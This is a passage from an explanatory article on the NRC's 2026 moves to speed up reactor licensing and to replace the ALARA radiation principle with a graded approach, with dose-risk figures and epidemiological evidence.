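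The NRC also chose an unusually quick procedure, a direct final rule, which is meant for uncontroversial changes. It issued an identical proposed rule as a fallback. The direct final rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) objects that this lets the change through with less scrutiny than usual. The complaint is fair, because the subject was plainly controversial. *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress had already protested in July about a bill to limit the committee's reviews.

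Objectors have some leverage. On 4 December the NRC withdrew a rule renewing its certification of the AP1000, the reactor design used at Vogtle, after receiving an adverse comment on a companion proposal (EconoTimes, *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*).

*Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes a version of the July bill that, unlike the NRC's rule, would let the committee itself decline to review an application that raised no unique, novel or noteworthy issues. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, said he would support the bill only if it was amended. The House passed it in November, but it has not become law, so the committee must still review applications for construction permits and operating licenses.

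Even some supporters of faster licensing worry about openness. In comments on a separate rule about advisory committees, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked the NRC to keep the committee's substantive discussions public. It also objected to a change that would let the agency skip a 30-day comment period after issuing a rule.

### The proposals due in 2027

The largest remaining proposal, "Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices", would amend the central regulations for power reactors, including Part 50 (construction permits and operating licenses), Part 52 (combined licenses and certified designs), Part 54 (license renewals), and Part 100 (where reactors may be built). The public had 46 days to comment.

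The microreactor proposal would create another framework, Part 57. Microreactors are very small, factory-built plants that developers hope to transport easily, and the US Army wants them for remote bases. Larger reactors could also qualify if their potential for harm was similarly low. Like the October rule, the proposal would let applicants use earlier authorizations from the Departments of Energy and War.

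The NRC also wants to narrow its environmental reviews, Murphy reports. The security proposal responds to the order's instruction to remove unnecessary burdens, and would amend regulations on the physical protection of plants, workers' fitness for duty and the storage of spent fuel. Its 31-day comment period was one of the shortest.

### Is the 18-month limit binding?

For now the limit is a target. In September Nieh described the order's deadlines as "timelines we are challenging ourselves to meet". An applicant whose review runs late does not automatically get a license, and the fee caps do not require the agency to reach a decision.

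A bill sponsored by Senator Cynthia Lummis would write the 18-month and 12-month limits into law, so that a later president could not simply revoke them. Nucleation Capital's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026* lists the bill as still in committee.

### Have reviews become faster?

TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming is the best-known case. The NRC planned to spend 27 months on the construction permit and took 18, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). But those 18 months run from May 2024, when the agency accepted the application, to December 2025, when staff finished their safety evaluation. TerraPower waited nearly two years in total, from applying in March 2024 until the commissioners authorized the permit in March 2026.

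Long Mott, a four-reactor project at a Dow chemical site in Texas, is a stronger example. The NRC accepted the application in May 2025 and issued the permit 18 months later, on 9 November 2026. The order counts from the "first required step". If that means the company's submission of its application, at the end of March 2025, the NRC missed the order's limit by a little over a month. Staff finished the safety review in October, and the permit followed within weeks, compared with about three months for TerraPower. Simpler mandatory hearings may have helped.

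In September the alliance expected the Tennessee Valley Authority's project at Clinch River to take 17 months. That project had a head start because the NRC had approved the site for small reactors in 2019. The agency also renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, which meets the order's limit for existing reactors. But Robinson has run since 1971, and a renewal review mostly concerns how the owner will manage aging equipment, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the NRC can assess a new design.

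The improvement is therefore real, but the order explains only part of it. About two-thirds of TerraPower's 18-month review was over when Trump signed the order, and the NRC had already sped up its reviews of Kairos Power's test reactors. None of the rules issued in October or November applied to the Long Mott review. An NRC spokesperson told August that staff had finished that review early by using a core team of technical experts and working closely with the applicant. The alliance likewise credits "disciplined project management and clear communication". The order probably reinforced these practices by giving managers a deadline that the President cared about, and the ADVANCE Act had been encouraging the same practices since 2024.

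All three new projects sought construction permits and would need separate permission to operate. The Long Mott permit "does not authorize operation", and Dow has not yet decided whether to build.

Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the two-step process hides the safety risks of faster reviews. When staff finished the TerraPower evaluation, he argued that they could have met the schedule only by ignoring serious safety questions or deferring them until the company applied to operate the plant, when it might be too late to fix any problems. Nieh says the Long Mott review proved the agency "can do rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines".

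A construction permit has always rested on a preliminary design, so deferral alone does not show that a review was careless. But Lyman's concern about timing is valid, because a fault that would be cheap to correct in the design may be very expensive to correct once the plant is built, and a company that has spent billions will press hard for its license. The operating license reviews will test the faster process much better than the permits have.

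Industry groups care about predictability as much as speed. Niko McMurray of ClearPath, a conservative clean energy group, told August that predictable licensing gives companies "the certainty to invest in new technologies". Predictability depends on having enough reviewers. A core team of experts can handle a few well-prepared applications, but assembling a team for each project will be harder if applications multiply while experienced staff keep leaving. Members of Congress raised staff attrition when a House subcommittee considered the nuclear bills in July, according to Nuclear News' *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026).

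### What Congress has changed

On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a broad permitting law that contains four nuclear bills. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced the signing, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* lists the four bills by section.

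As introduced in 2025, the *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* would let the NRC issue a construction permit without a hearing if it gives 30 days' notice and nobody affected requests one. Trump could not make this change by executive order. The commissioners would no longer have to examine an unopposed application in public. The bill would also require informal procedures for any hearings the NRC holds, which usually means less cross-examination of witnesses, and it would apply to pending applications.

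Another of the bills concerns plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel. The version the House passed on 9 November lets companies start building at their own risk before they receive an NRC license, and gives the agency 180 days to write the necessary rules, according to Headwaters Wire's *US House passes bill allowing at-risk enrichment plant construction* (2026).

The other two deal with problems that the order did not address or made worse. The first lets the NRC's chairman pay career senior executives up to 110 percent of the usual maximum, which may help the agency keep experienced managers but does nothing for the engineers below them. The second requires more openness about the Department of Energy's safety standards and how it authorizes reactors. Applicants can now cite those authorizations to the NRC, so outsiders have more reason to examine how the department reached them.

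## What is changing in the radiation standards?

The NRC proposes to keep its numerical limits on radiation doses but drop the requirement to reduce doses further where reasonable. It would also keep the scientific model of radiation risk that Trump called flawed in the order, because the agency found no usable replacement. Doses at existing plants would probably change little, but new reactors could be built with less shielding.

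### Dose limits, LNT and ALARA

US regulators measure radiation doses in rem, a unit that reflects both the energy the body absorbs and how harmful the type of radiation is. One rem is 1,000 millirem, or 10 millisieverts in international units. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and artificial sources, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026).

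A dose limit is the most radiation that a licensee, such as a power plant or a hospital, may expose a person to in a year. The limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem, not counting background radiation and the person's own medical treatment. The limit for an adult worker is 5 rem (5,000 millirem).

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is an assumption about cancer risk at doses below those limits. Some injuries, such as radiation burns, occur only above a certain dose, so a limit can prevent them completely. Radiation can also cause cancer, but whether it does in any one person is a matter of chance. Under LNT, that chance rises in a straight line from zero, so half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is entirely safe.

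If that is right, doses under the limit still carry some risk. Regulators therefore added a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A licensee must keep reducing doses below the limit as long as the reduction is worth the cost and trouble.

A standard estimate puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 percent per sievert, or 5 in 10,000 per rem. Applied to the limits, it gives these results:

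| | Public limit | Worker limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dose in one year | 0.1 rem | 5 rem |
| Added risk of fatal cancer from that year | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| Dose if repeated every year | 7 rem over 70 years | 200 rem over 40 years |
| Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer | 0.35% | 10% |

About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, and a lifetime of exposure at the public limit would raise that figure to 20.35 percent. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a career at the worker limit would add 20 percent to lifetime cancer risk. His figure is probably higher than the table's because it includes cancers that patients survive. Both figures are far above the one death per 1,000 workers that the federal workplace safety agency treats as a significant risk, but very few workers receive doses near the limit.

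ALARA calls for comparing the cost of a protective measure with the value of the dose it averts. Suppose a shield would spare ten workers 0.2 rem each per year for ten years. It would avert 20 person-rem, the sum of the individual doses avoided. The NRC values each person-rem averted at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, so the shield is reasonable if it costs less than $104,000. A full analysis would also discount future benefits and subtract the dose workers receive while installing the shield. Since the risk of death is 5 in 10,000 per rem, the NRC's valuation implies spending about $10 million to prevent one death.

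### How dangerous are low doses?

Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A 2012 study by Ozasa and colleagues covered 86,611 of them, including 10,929 who had died of solid cancers by the end of 2003. Among people who were 30 at the time of the bombing, a dose of one gray (about 100 rem for this kind of radiation) raised the rate of death from solid cancer at age 70 by 42 percent. The study's best estimate of a threshold dose was zero. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, considers the risk in this group proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

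The survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas nuclear workers accumulate theirs over years. INWORKS, a study of 309,932 monitored workers in France, Britain and the United States, is therefore more relevant to the NRC's rules. Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancers, and that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray (90 percent confidence interval: 27 to 77 percent). For cumulative doses below 0.1 gray, or about 10 rem, the estimated increase per gray was roughly twice as large, though less certain. The researchers had no direct data on smoking, but excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly. Pappas writes that research on nuclear workers found an increased risk below 100 millirem, but probably meant 100 milligray, a dose about a hundred times larger.

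The effects of much smaller doses are nearly impossible to study because cancer is so common. Under LNT, a dose of 1 rem raises a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.05 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about ten million exposed and ten million unexposed people until they died. For a dose of 10 rem, about 100,000 people in each group would be enough. Even then, a slight difference in how much the two groups smoked could have a larger effect than the radiation.

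Supporters of a threshold rely mainly on biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, the body eliminates some cells that are beyond repair, and a small dose may strengthen these defenses. Spreading a dose over years also gives the defenses time to work. The NRC accepts that these effects make it harder to estimate low-dose risk by extending a straight line from high doses. But its staff argued in 2012 that a true threshold would require DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be incapable of causing harm. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis by Gilbert and colleagues, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

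So LNT is a reasonable approximation for cumulative doses of several rem, but nobody knows how accurate it is for a few millirem. Seventy years of exposure at the public limit totals 7 rem, which is within the range INWORKS covered, although the workers accumulated their doses faster.

### Why the NRC kept the model

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitioners argued that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. They wanted to double the worker limit to 10 rem, raise the public limit to match, abolish ALARA, and end the stricter limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found "no compelling evidence" on whether hormesis was a valid basis for radiation rules, and noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported using it.

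Pressure for change returned in 2025. Two months after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory published a review arguing that research had not detected harm from doses of up to 5 rem a year. The laboratory suggested raising the public limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation, which is an odd reason to change a safety limit. INWORKS is also hard to reconcile with the review's reading of the evidence.

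Trump had ordered the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". Under such limits, a dose below the limit would count as safe and nobody would have to reduce it. The NRC considered this but concluded that the science did not support it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In the proposed rule, the NRC writes that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model" exists. It reaffirms LNT as the best available model, and its revised definition of cancer-type effects still treats them as having no threshold "for radiation protection purposes".

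The NRC therefore reconsidered the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, as the order required, but did not reach the conclusion Trump evidently wanted. It focused instead on the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle. It says LNT had turned ALARA into a habit of cutting doses regardless of cost.

### The graded approach

The NRC published the proposed rule on 15 July 2026, about three months later than planned. Licensees must currently keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Under the proposed rule, they would instead have to use "a graded approach to dose management" to keep doses "within the limits". Staying within the limits would become the goal of the regulation, whereas a good program has until now kept doses well below them.

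Under a graded approach, a licensee must take more precautions as expected doses rise. The NRC gives these examples:

| Expected dose in a year | What the licensee does |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 100 millirem | Trains the worker in radiation protection |
| Worker, above 500 millirem | Monitors the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, above 5 rem | Uses a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
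| Public, below 25 millirem | No further analysis |
| Public, 25 to 100 millirem | Compares the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit |

The training and monitoring requirements already exist. The examples for workers leave a wide gap between 500 millirem and 5 rem, which the NRC plans to fill with guidance on measures such as shielding and extra work planning. A company could use the $5,200 test to decide whether a measure was worthwhile. But guidance describes only one acceptable way to comply, whereas ALARA is part of the regulation. The three draft documents that the NRC issued with the proposal did not include the main guidance for power plant workers, so the public had to judge the new approach without it.

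The $5,200 figure is based on a fixed risk per rem, however small the dose, so the system meant to correct the excesses of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would still rely on that model.

Other parts of the proposal loosen the rules more directly:

- **Workers:** A company could let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the worker's five-year total stayed within 25 rem. An existing procedure already allows 10 rem, but it has a lifetime cap and heavy paperwork, and no company has used it since the NRC created it in 1991. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part in the new one.
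- **Emissions:** The constraint on the dose from radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. For wastewater from power reactors, Pappas reports, the present objective is only 3 millirem.
- **Exceptions to the public limit:** A licensee can now ask to expose members of the public to as much as 500 millirem a year. The NRC would remove that ceiling, although it expects to approve higher doses mainly for short periods or small populations.
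- **Accidents:** For some of the accidents that a reactor's designers must plan for, the NRC now accepts calculated doses of no more than 2.5 or 6.3 rem. It would accept 10 rem for all of them.

Nieh's statement that the limits are "not changing" is true of the standard limits but leaves out the new exceptions. Pappas writes that exposing the public to more than 100 millirem would still be forbidden unless the NRC authorized it, which it could do case by case.

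The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026). Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* notes that the department's authority over radiation exposure is generally limited to its own employees, contractors and federal facilities. Its decision still matters for commercial reactors because companies can now cite an Energy Department authorization when they apply to the NRC. If the NRC kept ALARA, some of those companies might have to add protection the department had not required.

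Many states regulate hospitals, industrial users and other holders of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC, and they would also have to remove ALARA from their own versions of the main regulation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety includes the ALARA principle, and the NRC argues that its graded approach satisfies it. That is debatable. The international definition of the equivalent duty, "optimization", still uses the words "as low as reasonably achievable", while the NRC's new regulation aims only to keep doses within the limits.

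The public comment period closed on 31 August. ASNT (2026), a society for people who inspect materials with radiation and other methods, reports that participants at a public meeting had complained that the period was too short for such a large change, and that the NRC refused to extend it. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, and it would take effect 30 days later.

### Is ALARA too vague?

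Nieh told reporters that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity". The agency says nobody knows when a dose is low enough to satisfy ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), so inspectors can enforce the rule inconsistently. Companies differ widely in what they will pay to avert a person-rem, and they generally pay much more than the NRC's own figure. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that in practice people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told McDermott that ALARA had created a "moving target".

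Excessive caution can also hurt workers. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body chartered by Congress, gave the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress more harmful than the radiation. Higley likes some parts of the proposal and finds others problematic. Her council had not taken a formal position when she spoke.

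Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows such trade-offs, and that critics mistake it for a duty to reduce doses at any cost. He wants the NRC to improve the principle. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, also sees a need for clarity, but she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" rather than scrap ALARA. She is open to being convinced that the graded approach will work as well.

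The NRC took Lyman's view in 2021, when it told the petitioners that ALARA required reasonable measures and not the lowest possible dose. It now says that this description is still correct but that practice has drifted from it, and that another clarification would not be a lasting solution. It does not convincingly explain why a clarification would not last. The NRC could have removed much of the ambiguity by writing its $5,200 test into the ALARA regulation.

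The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also defended the change in a press release by describing the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That is doubtful for workers, because two years at their limit add up to 10 rem, and INWORKS found more cancer deaths among workers with cumulative doses below that. The agency's own proposal cites the conclusion that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

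### Will doses rise?

Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute says plants will keep reducing doses. "It's not like we're just going to throw open the doors," he told McDermott. Companies have a financial reason to keep doses down, because work in areas with more radiation requires restricted access and extra surveys. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), existing radiation protection programs would satisfy the new rule, so no plant would have to change what it does.

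Historical dose data give True some support. The NRC's annual exposure reports show that workers' combined dose fell from about 790 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to about 330 in 1990, while ALARA was still only a recommendation (it became binding in 1994). But the 1980 figure was unusually high because of plant modifications after the Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC was already pressing companies to reduce doses.

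Worker doses could rise a great deal without exceeding the legal limit. US reactor workers with a measurable dose now average roughly 0.1 rem a year, about one-fiftieth of the limit. If the average rose to 0.5 rem, still only a tenth of the limit, the added risk of fatal cancer over a 40-year career would rise from 0.2 percent to 1 percent under LNT. An increase that large seems unlikely at existing plants, where the shielding is in place and the staff have long followed ALARA.

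Unbuilt reactors are a greater concern because they have no established practice that keeps doses low, and a decision to install less shielding affects workers for decades. Nieh expects little change at large existing plants and says the benefit will go to companies designing smaller reactors. The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save industry only $9.53 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a single large plant. If that estimate is right, ALARA was not much of an obstacle to nuclear power. Significant savings would probably have to come from designs that allow higher doses.

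For the public, the argument is mainly about emissions. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering program at Kansas State University, told Pappas that plants now work to levels well below 25 millirem, and he is not sure they will stay there "without that regulatory pressure". Lyman also singled out this change. The NRC replies that its calculations assume a hypothetical person with unusually high exposure, and that real people receive much less. At the meeting ASNT reported on, NRC staff member David Garmon said licensees would still have to record and monitor their releases "down to zero".

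The risk to any one neighbor is small in either case. The NRC calculates that 70 years at 10 millirem a year would cause 3.5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people, and 70 years at 25 millirem a year would cause about 9. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied air emissions from 412 licensed facilities before the present constraint took effect, it found that most produced doses of no more than 1 millirem a year and none exceeded 10. Those results suggest that few facilities need the higher constraint. They also mean that emissions could rise substantially without exceeding it.

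Higley's main concern is that the NRC would abolish ALARA and still let workers receive 5 rem a year. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year. The NRC has declined to adopt that limit, partly because workers' actual doses were already lower, and it acknowledges that ALARA practices are generally the reason they were. Without ALARA, the case for keeping the higher limit on those grounds is much weaker. If industry is right that doses will stay low, a 2-rem limit would cost nuclear plants very little.
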